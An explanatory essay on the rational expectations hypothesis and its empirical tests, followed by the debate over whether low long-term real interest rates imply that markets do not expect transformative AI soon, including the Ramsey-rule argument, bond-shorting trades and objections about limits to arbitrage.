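# Rational expectations and reading AI timelines from market prices

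## The rational expectations hypothesis and its tests

The rational expectations hypothesis assumes that people make the best forecasts their information allows, so they could not have predicted the errors they make. The American economist John Muth proposed it in 1961, and from the 1970s it became the standard treatment of expectations in macroeconomics and finance. Economists also use it to infer investors' beliefs from asset prices, and since 2023 they have used it to infer beliefs about AI from bond yields.

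A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. A bond that pays 4% when investors expect prices to rise by 2.5% has a real rate of about 1.5%. Nobody observes expected inflation directly, but many governments sell inflation-linked bonds, such as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) in the United States. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates. The efficient market hypothesis is that asset prices already reflect the available information. It applies rational expectations to markets for stocks and bonds. If investors forecast well and trade on their forecasts, only news should move prices.

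### Muth's farm market

Economists in the 1950s knew that expectations mattered, and they filled the gap in their models with formulas. People expected last year's price, say, or last year's price plus a fraction of the latest change. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, objected that little evidence tied these formulas to the way an economy works. He proposed instead that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". In modern notation:

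p^e(t) = E[p(t) | information at t−1]

Here p(t) is the price in season t, p^e(t) is the price people expect for that season, and E[ · | · ] is the average outcome that a correct model of the market implies, given what people knew one season earlier.

Muth worked out the idea for a crop that takes a season to grow and cannot be stored. Farmers decide how much to plant from the price they expect, and the price they get depends on how much they all planted. In an example with invented numbers, buyers take 90 − p tonnes at price p, and farmers harvest 0.8 tonnes for each unit of the price they expected, p^e. The market clears when the two amounts are equal, so p = 90 − 0.8p^e. The farmers in this example expect last season's price, starting from a price of 60.

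| Season | Price farmers expect | Price they get | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 42 | −18 |
| 2 | 42 | 56.4 | +14.4 |
| 3 | 56.4 | 44.9 | −11.5 |
| 4 | 44.9 | 54.1 | +9.2 |

When farmers expect a high price, they plant heavily and the price turns out low, and then the reverse happens. Economists call this pattern a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a supply-and-demand diagram. Each error is −0.8 times the one before it, so a farmer who tracked past errors could predict the next one.

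The rational forecast is 50, because 90 − 0.8 × 50 = 50. It is the only forecast that comes true when every farmer holds it. If all the other farmers expect 60, a rational farmer should expect 42, so 50 is the best forecast only if the others expect it too. Unpredictable weather does not change the rational forecast. If a drought reduces the harvest by five tonnes, the price is 55 and the farmers are wrong by five, but nobody could have known that at planting time.

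Muth expected farmers to end up near 50 because better forecasts are profitable. If economic theory forecast prices much better than firms did, an insider could make money by running a farm on the theory or by selling forecasts to other farmers, until the advantage disappeared. He did not assume that farmers solve equations, agree with one another or forecast perfectly. He argued that individual mistakes have a negligible effect on the market as long as they are not strongly correlated across firms.

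He also had some evidence, though he was cautious about it. In the cobweb model, farmers' forecasts move in the opposite direction to outcomes, but surveys of the time found that the two moved together and that forecasts understated the size of changes. Rational forecasts should understate changes, because an outcome that equals the forecast plus an unpredictable error must vary more than the forecast does. The price cycles of hogs and cattle were also too long for the cobweb model, in which prices peak every second season.

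### What Lucas added

*The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2025) traces how Robert Lucas, with Edward Prescott, extended rational expectations from a single market to models of a whole economy. In Lucas's 1972 model of money, people live on two separate islands, and the young must forecast future prices to decide how much to work and save. A young seller who sees a high price cannot tell whether sellers are scarce on her island or the government has issued more money everywhere, so she works somewhat harder in either case. As a result, an unexpected increase in money raises output for a while, whereas an increase that everybody foresaw raises only prices.

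The technical step was to write the price as a function of the money supply, its growth, and the share of young people on each island, which together describe the state of this economy. People forecast prices by forecasting those three variables, so economists could derive the forecasts from the model instead of assuming a forecasting formula. The people in the model are rational but poorly informed, a combination that later became important for interpreting surveys.

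Lucas's second contribution, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was to warn that patterns of behaviour estimated under one policy may change when the policy does. The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. If a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, people come to expect higher inflation and the pattern breaks down.

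The same thing can happen in Muth's market. Muth showed that when shocks to supply are permanent, the rational forecast is a weighted average of past prices. The weight on the latest price is β/(β + γ), where β measures how strongly buyers respond to price and γ how strongly farmers do. With the slopes used above, 1 and 0.8, the weight is 0.56. If a new policy makes buyers twice as responsive, the weight rises to 0.71. An economist who had estimated 0.56 from decades of harvests and assumed it was fixed would then forecast badly, because the farmers had adapted.

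### Efficient markets and the cost of information

In 1970, Eugene Fama gave the efficient market hypothesis its standard form, which is that prices "fully reflect" available information. Thomas Sargent derives it from rational expectations in the Econlib encyclopedia. Investors search all the information they can find, including patterns in past prices, and buy the stocks from which they expect unusually high returns. Their buying raises those prices until the expected returns are no longer unusually high. Adjusted for dividends and discounting, today's price is then the best predictor of tomorrow's, and the changes are unpredictable.

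Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a limit to this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If research costs money and prices reveal everything the researchers learned, other traders can get that information from the price for free, so nobody will pay for research. Such prices therefore can't last, but neither can prices that contain no research, because the first trader to do some would make a profit.

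They resolved this by adding noise to the model. Some trading happens for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, so outsiders can infer from the price only part of what informed traders know. As more traders pay for information, the price reflects more of it, and the advantage of being informed shrinks until it just covers the cost. Prices end up nearly fully informative when information is cheap and good, but much less so when it is expensive or poor. A price can therefore be the best public estimate and still omit much of the information that someone could have found.

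### Share prices and the joint-hypothesis problem

Robert Shiller's *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981) turned Muth's remark about variability into a test. If a share price is a rational forecast of the discounted value of future dividends, it should vary less than that value does. Shiller took American data back to 1871 and calculated, for each year, the price that an investor with perfect foresight of later dividends would have paid. This price changed smoothly and hardly moved even in the Great Depression, which cut dividends for only a few years, while actual share prices collapsed. By his measure, actual prices were five to thirteen times too volatile.

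Critics first attacked the statistics. Terry Marsh and Robert Merton pointed out in 1986 that managers deliberately smooth dividends, so a company's value can change greatly over a century of steady dividends, and Shiller's inequality need not hold in that case. Critics also objected that Shiller held the discount rate constant in his main test. If investors demand a higher return in bad times, because they are short of money or nervous, share prices will fall in a slump even when everybody forecasts dividends perfectly.

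That second objection is an example of what Fama called the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of market efficiency also tests a model of what the price should have been. When the test fails, investors may have made a mistake or the model may be wrong, and economists cannot tell which from price data alone.

### Asking people what they expect

Surveys avoid this problem because they measure expectations directly, without a model of prices. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, collected six surveys of expected stock returns, covering various periods between 1963 and 2011. The respondents included individual investors, chief financial officers and writers of investment newsletters. Their expectations moved together across the surveys and rose after the market had risen. Converted into percentages, expectations in the Gallup survey peaked at 14.27%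 in January 2000, just before the dot-com crash, and hit their low of 3.9% in February 2009, just before the market turned up. In a chart from NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations*, Gallup's series and the past year's return on the S&P 500 nearly coincide. Money also flowed into mutual funds when expectations were high, which is evidence that investors acted on them.

Greenwood and Shleifer then compared the surveys with the expected returns that economists calculate from dividends, consumption and market valuations. If investors were rational and the economists' models were right, the two should have matched. Instead they were negatively correlated, and when the surveyed investors were optimistic, later returns were on average low.

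This finding weakens the defence against Shiller. As Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) explain, the leading rational models produce volatile share prices by having investors demand, and expect, higher returns in bad times, whereas surveyed investors expect lower returns in bad times. The finding also bears on Muth's argument that mistakes cancel out, which requires that people do not all err in the same direction. A defender can still answer that the people in the surveys do not set the price, and Greenwood and Shleifer favour models in which other investors take the opposite side of the extrapolators' trades. A defender who gives this answer can maintain that some investors are rational, but gives up the idea that the market as a whole behaves like a rational investor.

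The hypothesis should fit professional forecasters better. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) introduced a test that compares forecast revisions with the errors that follow. If forecasters use news fully, a rise in their average inflation forecast should not predict whether inflation will come in above or below the new figure. Inflation tended to come in above it, by a further 1.2 percentage points for each point of upward revision, which means that average forecasts moved too little. The pattern was clear for 8 of 13 economic variables.

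Coibion and Gorodnichenko took their finding to be consistent with rational forecasters. If each forecaster sees a different, noisy piece of the news, each is right to revise cautiously, and the average forecast will lag behind the news. The islanders in Lucas's model would do the same. But on this account, each forecaster's errors should still be unpredictable from her own revisions. This prediction can be tested with individual forecasts.

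Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested 22 series of forecasts from two American surveys, the oldest running from 1968 to 2016. The average forecast again moved too little in 17 of the 22 series. Individual forecasters mostly moved too much. In 14 series, upward revisions tended to be followed by outcomes below the new forecast, and this pattern was statistically significant at the 5% level in 8 of them.

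The two findings are compatible. Suppose inflation will rise by two points, and two forecasters each find a different clue that points to one point of that rise. Neither sees the other's clue, so each should forecast a rise of one point, but both forecast 1.5. Each has overreacted to her own clue, yet their average forecast is still below two. Bordalo and colleagues estimate an overreaction of about this size, 50% more than the news warrants.

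Some of the exceptions concern interest rates. Individual forecasts of short-term rates moved too little, while those of ten-year Treasury yields moved too much. Forecasters also persistently overestimated interest rates. Between 1992 and 2016, as yields trended downwards, their average forecast of the ten-year yield three quarters ahead was about half a percentage point too high. Bordalo and colleagues doubt that the results come from forecasters shading their answers for professional reasons, because a forecaster who feared errors in one direction more than in the other would be wrong on average, and outside interest rates the average errors were mostly close to zero.

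### Learning about slow trends

Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, offer an explanation other than stubbornness for a quarter-century of forecasts that were too high. They point out that survey tests also involve a joint hypothesis, since the tests assume that forecasters know the true model of the economy, "parameter values and all", whereas real forecasters have to learn it from the data.

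Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who learn by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update beliefs on evidence. These forecasters treat the interest rate as the sum of several parts, some that fade and one that drifts permanently. They must estimate the size of the drift, but they can learn little about it from quarterly movements. In 1951 they start out giving little weight to large permanent drifts, which was sensible after a long history of stable rates under gold and silver standards. Interest rates then rose and fell greatly over the following decades, and the simulated forecasters made the same kinds of error as the real ones, including persistent bias.

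In further simulations, where the true model was known, forecasters were still far from it after 70 years. Those who initially underestimated the persistence of interest rates reacted too little to news, those who initially overestimated it reacted too much, and those who started with the correct estimate showed no anomaly.

The reply is good but has limits. A researcher who may choose the starting beliefs can choose ones that fit the data, even if these particular beliefs look reasonable. The model explains average forecasts better than it explains individuals' overreaction, for which Farmer and colleagues suggest adding a psychological element. Slow learning can also explain only errors about slow-moving processes, since they expect people to quickly learn patterns that repeat often, such as the seasons.

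### Three claims under one name

"Rational expectations" can mean that each person forecasts rationally, that prices aggregate information well, or that people know the true model of the economy. Evidence against one of these claims is not necessarily evidence against the others.

Individual rationality has done worst in direct tests. Professionals overreact, and *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar) describes departures from fully informed rational expectations as pervasive, particularly among households. Prices may still aggregate information well if mistakes cancel out, or if better-informed traders bet enough money against them. How often this happens is still disputed, for the reasons Fama, Grossman and Stiglitz gave.

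Knowledge of the true model is a much stronger requirement, and Moll has recently criticized it. He considers models in which households differ in income and wealth, and interest rates depend on how wealth is distributed among them. To predict mortgage rates, a family with rational expectations must therefore forecast the whole distribution of wealth and the saving decisions of all other households. Representing that distribution on a computer can take 100,000 numbers, and specialists struggle to solve the resulting equations. Moll finds it implausible that ordinary families solve them.

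He would keep the assumptions that people do the best they can given their beliefs and that markets clear, but would have people forecast prices directly, with the forecasts taken from surveys of actual beliefs or from rules people learn. He concedes that the case for any particular replacement is still speculative. A defender could reply that Muth never required farmers to solve the model, only to forecast prices roughly correctly. But that defence has to explain how farmers come to do so. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that the literature was vague on this point, and noted that competition weeds out poor forecasters only under certain conditions on the cost and difficulty of forecasting well.

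Farmers can learn about a crop through repetition. Twenty harvests would let a farmer estimate that 0.8, and farmers who kept getting it wrong would lose money every other year. With an unprecedented event, investors have no past errors to correct, none of them has yet gone broke by misjudging it, and the existing data come from an economy in which it had not happened. Their forecasts then depend mostly on their starting beliefs, as they did for the simulated forecasters of interest rates, who at least had new data every quarter. Two investors can reason without mistakes, trade on everything they know and still disagree about such an event until it happens. Until then, the market price will be some average of their starting beliefs, weighted most heavily toward whoever has the most money and confidence.

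## The case that low real rates mean markets do not expect transformative AI soon

Transformative AI would be an event of this kind. In the debate over interest rates, the term covers AI that raises economic growth to about 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Nothing like either has happened, so forecasters have mostly surveyed AI researchers or estimated when computers will match the processing power of the brain. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, complained in an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors (*Basil Halperin*) that there is no good long-range prediction market on AI. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus average their users' predictions, but the users have no money at stake.

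In *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates to infer whether markets expect transformative AI soon. They later expanded the post into a working paper, with a version dated June 2026. They argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would save less, whether they expected a boom or extinction, which would make long-term real rates very high. Since rates are low, either markets do not expect transformative AI soon or markets are wrong.

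### The Ramsey rule

The argument starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation linking the real interest rate to growth:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real rate and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. Time discounting, ρ, is the return people require for waiting even when they expect to be no richer later. It includes impatience and the chance of dying before they can spend the money. σ measures how much people want to smooth their spending over time. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much if σ = 1, and a quarter as much if σ = 2.

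Suppose that σ is 1, ρ is 1%, and everybody expects to spend 30% more next year. An extra dollar next year is then worth about 76 cents today, because people will be richer and are slightly impatient. People will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.31, and at any lower rate they would rather borrow and spend now. Not everyone can borrow at once, so the rate has to rise to about 31%. With 2% growth, the rate would be about 3%.

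Economists disagree about σ. Chow and colleagues' working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), cites a usual range that corresponds to values between 0.5 and 5. Even at 0.5, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 16%. The paper finds that faster growth also raises the rate in models where people cannot insure against losing income and in models where generations overlap, though the level of the rate differs. There are a few exceptions, such as an economy in which people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's.

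Extinction risk raises real interest rates through ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year and expects her income to stay the same if it survives. If she can borrow $10 without interest, she should, because she expects to repay only $5 on average. She becomes indifferent to borrowing only when she must repay $20, an interest rate of 100%. Lenders who share her beliefs would demand the same rate, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay them or to spend the money.

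Borrowing by companies would also push real rates up. Halperin explains in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that firms that expect high returns from AI borrow heavily to build data centres and compete for whatever savings remain.

### When nobody knows if or when it will arrive

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of fast growth. To see what uncertainty does, take a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in T years. Its price today is the average value of that dollar to its holder across all possible futures. If transformative AI arrives well before the bond matures, the dollar is worth almost nothing to the holder, who will be either dead or so rich that it makes no difference. If investors put the probability of this at p, the bond keeps its usual value only in the remaining 1 − p of futures. Its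 price falls to 1 − p of what it would otherwise have been, and its annual yield rises by about:

−ln(1 − p) / T

With an even chance over 30 years, this is ln 2 divided by 30, or 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance adds 0.35 points, and a 90% chance adds 7.7. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula ignores all other risks and treats the dollar as worthless once transformative AI arrives.

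An even chance of transformative AI therefore has far less than half the effect of certainty. If growth over the next 30 years were equally likely to be 2% or 30%, the formula would put the 30-year rate at about 5.3%, well below 17%, the midpoint of the 3% and 31% rates it gives for each growth rate alone. Investors give most weight to the futures in which they would need the money, which are those where growth stays at 2%.

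The formula does not distinguish between good and bad outcomes. After ten years of 30% growth, people are about 14 times richer, and with σ = 1 an extra dollar is worth about 7% of what it was. After extinction it is worth nothing. That difference is small for someone pricing a bond. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive the same result from a more general model, in which assets stop mattering to people after some unknown date. In that model, bond yields depend on how likely that date is to come before the bond matures, not on whether it brings extinction or unlimited consumption.

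The equivalence weakens if AI arrives shortly before the bond matures. If it arrives only a year before, people will be just 30% richer by then and will still value the money, so a boom affects the yield much less than extinction would. The equivalence also requires the bad outcome to be extinction, because a catastrophe that leaves survivors poor gives people a reason to save, which lowers real rates. Uncertainty about growth also lowers real rates. A common version of the Ramsey rule subtracts half of σ² times the variance of growth from the rate, so with σ = 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers it by half a point.

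### What the model predicts

Chow and colleagues put specific forecasts into a model of this kind. For the arrival of transformative AI, they used Ajeya Cotra's 2022 probabilities, which she based on comparing trends in computing power with estimates of how much computing the brain does. They smoothed these into a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. In the model, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, after which there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. They set ρ at 1% and σ at 1.

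| Forecast of transformative AI | Change in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 |
| Cotra's probabilities, about 45% by 2043 | +3.1 |
| 50% by 2032, same yearly chance afterwards | +6.5 |
| 50% by 2027, same yearly chance afterwards | +13.0 |

The changes are relative to a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, so Cotra's probabilities imply a rate of 5.9%. Raising the chance that the AI is misaligned, and so causes extinction, from 0 to 100% raises this prediction only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The simple formula comes close to these results. Cotra's yearly chances add up to about 63% over the 30 years, and for that total the formula gives an increase of just over 3.3 points.

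The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% a year, so a buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the purchasing power they put in. Anyone who expected to be either very rich or dead by 2071 would have had little reason to buy it. In the data Chow and colleagues collected, real rates had never exceeded 5%.

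Even without AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%, compared with an actual rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues regard this as a known flaw of simple models, which omit precautionary saving and other factors, and they rely on changes in the predicted rate rather than its level. They also tested a more pessimistic version with a 20% chance that growth stops permanently by 2053. Cotra's probabilities still raised the predicted rate by 2.1 percentage points.

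Low real rates are much stronger evidence against forecasts that imply a large rise in rates than against those that imply a small one. Real rates rose by about two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If such causes can move rates by two points in a year, nobody can detect the half point that a 10% chance by 2043 would add, but an increase of 6.5 or 13 points would be hard to miss.

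These two increases are so large partly because the scenarios assume that transformative AI could still arrive after the date by which it has a 50% chance. If the yearly chance that gives 50% by 2027 continues, transformative AI is about 98% likely within 30 years. Someone who gave equal odds to it arriving by 2027 and never arriving would expect the 30-year rate to rise by only about 2.3 points. Shorter bonds would be a better test of that belief.

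Halperin made a similar qualification in the Mercatus Center interview in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% rather than 2% or 3%. In his view, rates rule out only the extreme scenario over a short horizon.

### Longer timelines or mispriced bonds

Chow and colleagues see two possible conclusions. If markets use information well, low rates are evidence that transformative AI is further away than many people in the AI world believe, and those people should push back their forecasts of when it will arrive. If it is instead coming soon, real rates are much too low, and anyone who knows this can gain by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates will rise.

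Chow and colleagues lean towards the view that markets are right. Every asset price depends on interest rates, so an error of three percentage points in rates would misprice nearly everything, and they doubt that professional traders would pass up so much profit. They also cite cases in which prices seemed to reflect information the public lacked. After hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% while shares in producers of radioactive metals had not moved, and he correctly inferred that the bombs used lithium. Still, they present interest rates as one of several models a forecaster should consult. They consider it the best "outside view" available, meaning a forecast that requires no knowledge of how AI works.

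### Do growth expectations move real rates?

The argument needs the Ramsey rule to hold in practice. For the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues plotted the yields of inflation-linked bonds against economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Their data covered Britain from 1985, Canada from 1991, Australia from 1995 and the United States from 1999. For Canada and Australia, they plotted only the ten-year horizon. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. They found a similar pattern between ordinary bond yields and growth unadjusted for inflation in 39 countries, with data going back to 1954, but considered this weaker evidence. They wrote that if the fitted line were taken "far too seriously", the American ten-year rate of 1.6% implied average growth of 2.6% over the next decade.

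Chow and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of their analysis. They ran no formal statistical tests. The periods overlap, both rates and growth change slowly, and the four economies tend to grow and slow down together, so the charts contain much less information than the number of points suggests. The British series for the 20-year horizon begins in 1986, so by 2022 it did not cover two separate 20-year periods. Ageing populations and other slow changes may also have affected interest rates over these decades. They reply that growth of 30% would outweigh such influences, which is plausible, but no historical data can confirm it.

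Several earlier studies had found little or no relation between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list five, including Lunsford and West (2019) and Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024), with results ranging from a modest relation to a negative one. In their working paper, Chow and colleagues blame the way such studies measure real rates. Most bonds have not been inflation-linked, so researchers had to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from nominal yields, usually one extrapolated from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put expected US inflation at about 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Old government bonds also carried default risk, which raised their yields in wartime for reasons unrelated to growth.

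When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a year or two, so studies of short-term rates may find a negative relation between rates and growth even if faster long-run growth raises long-term rates.

For the working paper, Chow and colleagues used Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters, covering 89 countries over about 30 years. The forecasters predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues measured ten-year real rates from inflation-linked bonds where they existed, and otherwise by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They then removed an estimate of default risk and dropped observations with unusually large jumps, which they considered noise.

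When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, the real rate was 0.2 to 1 point higher, depending on the method, and 0.53 points higher on average. Changes in expectations and changes in rates were also related over periods from a few months to five years. The relation was positive in every main comparison and nearly always statistically significant at the 5% level.

This is better evidence than the charts because it covers far more countries and uses what people expected instead of what later happened. It supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. If 0.53 is taken as an estimate of σ, 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 17%, not 31%. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in real rate changes. Nobody in these surveys forecast growth close to 30%, so the argument extrapolates from small differences in expectations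 to a much larger one.

It is harder to establish whether growth expectations cause the higher rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test this using announcements of new patents, which should raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but they had not finished that section in the 2023 draft. In the abstract of the December 2024 version, renamed *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they write that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the cross-country findings of the June 2026 version as positive correlations.

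### Mortality and saving

Nobody has measured how extinction risk affects interest rates, because nobody knows how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues found a few studies of saving and the fear of nuclear war but judged them too limited to support firm conclusions, so they rely mostly on studies of people whose own life expectancy changed.

In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some areas before others. Baranov and Kohler (2018) found that people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. When another experiment in Malawi corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, they invested more in farming and livestock. In the United States, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned earlier that they carried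 it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These findings support the first step, that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. They do not show that interest rates would rise, since a few thousand people cannot move a national bond market, and going to college is a different decision from buying a bond. The findings may also understate the effect of extinction. A person who expects to die early may still save for her children, but she would have no reason to if they would die at the same time.

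### Why bonds and not stocks

In an appendix to the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give reasons to distrust stock prices as a measure of beliefs about AI, though stocks may seem a more natural place to look. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it could offset the effect of hopes for a boom on share prices, whereas both expectations raise bond yields. Even if all goes well, AI companies might not keep the profits, because governments could nationalize them or the companies could honour promises to give away very large profits. The company that builds transformative AI may also not be listed on a stock exchange. The working paper compares this problem to betting on car makers in 1900.

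Their last reason is that faster growth raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If a company's dividends grow forever at the same rate as the economy, its share price is the dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule gives:

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

With σ = 1, growth drops out of the formula, so a boom leaves the price unchanged. With σ = 2 and ρ = 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% reduces the price from 33 times the dividend to about 3 times. When σ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, so they cannot say whether faster growth should raise or lower the stock market as a whole. The prices of land and raw materials are hard to interpret for similar reasons, and they also depend on whether AI can find substitutes for them.

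A commenter on the appendix defended semiconductor stocks, arguing that most large chip makers are listed, that new competitors rarely displace them, and that they should outperform other companies if investors begin to expect transformative AI. He noted that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year. Comparing chip makers with the rest of the market partly avoids the problem with discount rates. But chip makers can also prosper in an economy that grows at 3% a year, so a rise in their share prices could reflect either a very profitable new industry or the start of explosive growth.

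## The case against reading AI timelines from interest rates

Some critics think long-term rates could stay low even if the best-informed investors expected transformative AI soon, because those investors have too little money to move rates or too little to gain from trying. Others think rates might not rise even if everyone expected it, because people who fear for their wages save more.

### The two trades

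One of the two trades that Chow and colleagues proposed is a bet that real rates will rise. An investor can make this bet by shorting bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and planning to buy them back for less. When a bond's yield rises by one percentage point, its price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, the average number of years until it pays out. One fund of long inflation-linked Treasuries has a duration of 20 years, so by this rule a rise of three points, about what Cotra's probabilities imply, would reduce its price by 60%. The rule exaggerates large moves, and the exact fall for a single payment due in 20 years is about 45%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

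Chow and colleagues estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in the Treasury market. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cost them 12%, or about $2 trillion. The $1 trillion counts only the losses on bonds maturing in over ten years, which are slightly more than half of the total. Bondholders would lose that much, but no one could gain as much by betting against them, because short sales on that scale would push the price down before the seller had finished.

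The other trade is to borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, before extinction or a boom makes it worth much less. Chow and colleagues recommended this to philanthropists in particular, who could use the money for AI safety work.

They acknowledged that the short is risky. Rates could fall first and force the investor to close her position at a loss, or AI could kill everyone before the market reacted. They thought the second outcome required both an extremely sudden takeoff and very inattentive markets. Borrowing to spend avoids this problem, because the borrower benefits immediately even if the market never changes its mind. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and a short seller usually has to leave the proceeds with her broker as collateral, so she can't spend them.

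### Would the short pay in time?

A rebuttal on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that money will be nearly worthless after transformative AI and concludes that informed investors won't bet on its arrival. A contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would give nothing useful to whoever holds it when it pays out, so nobody should buy it the day before, or the day before that, and its price today would be zero. Similarly, a bet on AI ties up an investor's capital until the investor is dead or doesn't need the winnings.

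An investor who believes in short timelines should instead spend more on herself, but no individual can spend enough to affect world interest rates. The critic estimated that rates would move only if something like tens of millions of people saved less, so they would reflect the views of well-off savers rather than those of the best-informed traders.

One reply is that a short pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, possibly years before AI arrives. The critic granted that this could happen but saw no reason to count on it, and is partly right. If AI will cause extinction, the short is a bet on what other investors will come to believe, and when. An investor who is certain of extinction in ten years, but gives even odds that other investors will notice in time, should count only half of the possible profit.

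In a boom, by contrast, money keeps some of its value for a while. With 30% growth and σ = 1, an extra dollar is still worth 77 cents a year after AI arrives and 27 cents after five years. Interest rates would be near 31%, and if investors expected that to last, a bond with 20 years to run would have lost almost all its value. The short seller could collect and enjoy her winnings even if nobody had anticipated the boom. The argument that the contract is worthless therefore applies to sudden extinction, or to a boom that makes everyone rich within weeks, but not to the 30% growth that the debate assumes.

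Bond prices could fall without tens of millions of households first cutting their retirement saving. If bond investors generally expected rates of 31% within a decade, they would refuse to hold 30-year bonds at 2%, and the price would fall. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out to their critics, this could happen without much trading, since a price changes when everyone revises what they are willing to pay. All of this requires the investors who hold most of the money in the bond market to share the belief.

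### How much money believers have

Other commenters on the forum doubted that investors who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most tasks, had enough capital to set market prices. One guessed in early 2023 that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly held less than $1 trillion, and said everyone else would gladly trade against them if they tried to push prices towards their own forecasts. Another asked the three economists to describe a world in which market prices imply AGI within 30 years while nearly all hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires reject the idea.

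The economists replied that the people who know most have the most to gain from trading, so their views should influence prices out of proportion to their numbers, as apparently happened with lithium in 1954. Halperin argued in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, recorded in 2025, that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, who is indifferent between buying and selling and is probably better informed than the average trader.

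The lithium case is a weak guide to Treasuries. A few informed buyers can move a mining company's shares when nobody else has a firm opinion about it, but they can't move a $17 trillion market whose other participants are confident that the economy will go on much as before. One commenter gave the example of the 2020 American presidential election, after which some people kept betting that Donald Trump would overturn his defeat. Well-informed bettors made a lot of money from them but for a while could not correct the odds.

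Limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. Halperin agreed that they are more severe for trades that take a long time to pay off. Four years before an election, betting markets give implausibly high odds to people who will never be president, because anyone who bets against them must lock up money for four years and may run out of it if the odds move against the bet first. A bet on 30-year bonds can take much longer to pay off. He therefore finds market prices most useful as evidence against very short timelines, and he said he was substantially more bullish about transformative AI than markets were.

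Believers also have better uses for their capital. According to the forum commenter who made the $1 trillion guess, the believers he knew mostly bought AI stocks, which offered higher returns than a bet on interest rates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the original post, expects rates to rise eventually, but he started a hedge fund that trades on AI more broadly. Halperin says press reports in 2025 put the fund at $1.5 billion and its return at 47%. The fund is about a hundredth of 1% of the size of the Treasury market, and if it earned 47% every year, it would need about 17 years to reach $1 trillion. Its success could persuade other investors sooner, but profits alone will not quickly give accurate forecasters enough capital to set bond prices.

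### New goods and the value of a dollar

The objections so far concern who trades. The rest concern whether people who expect transformative AI would want to save less at all.

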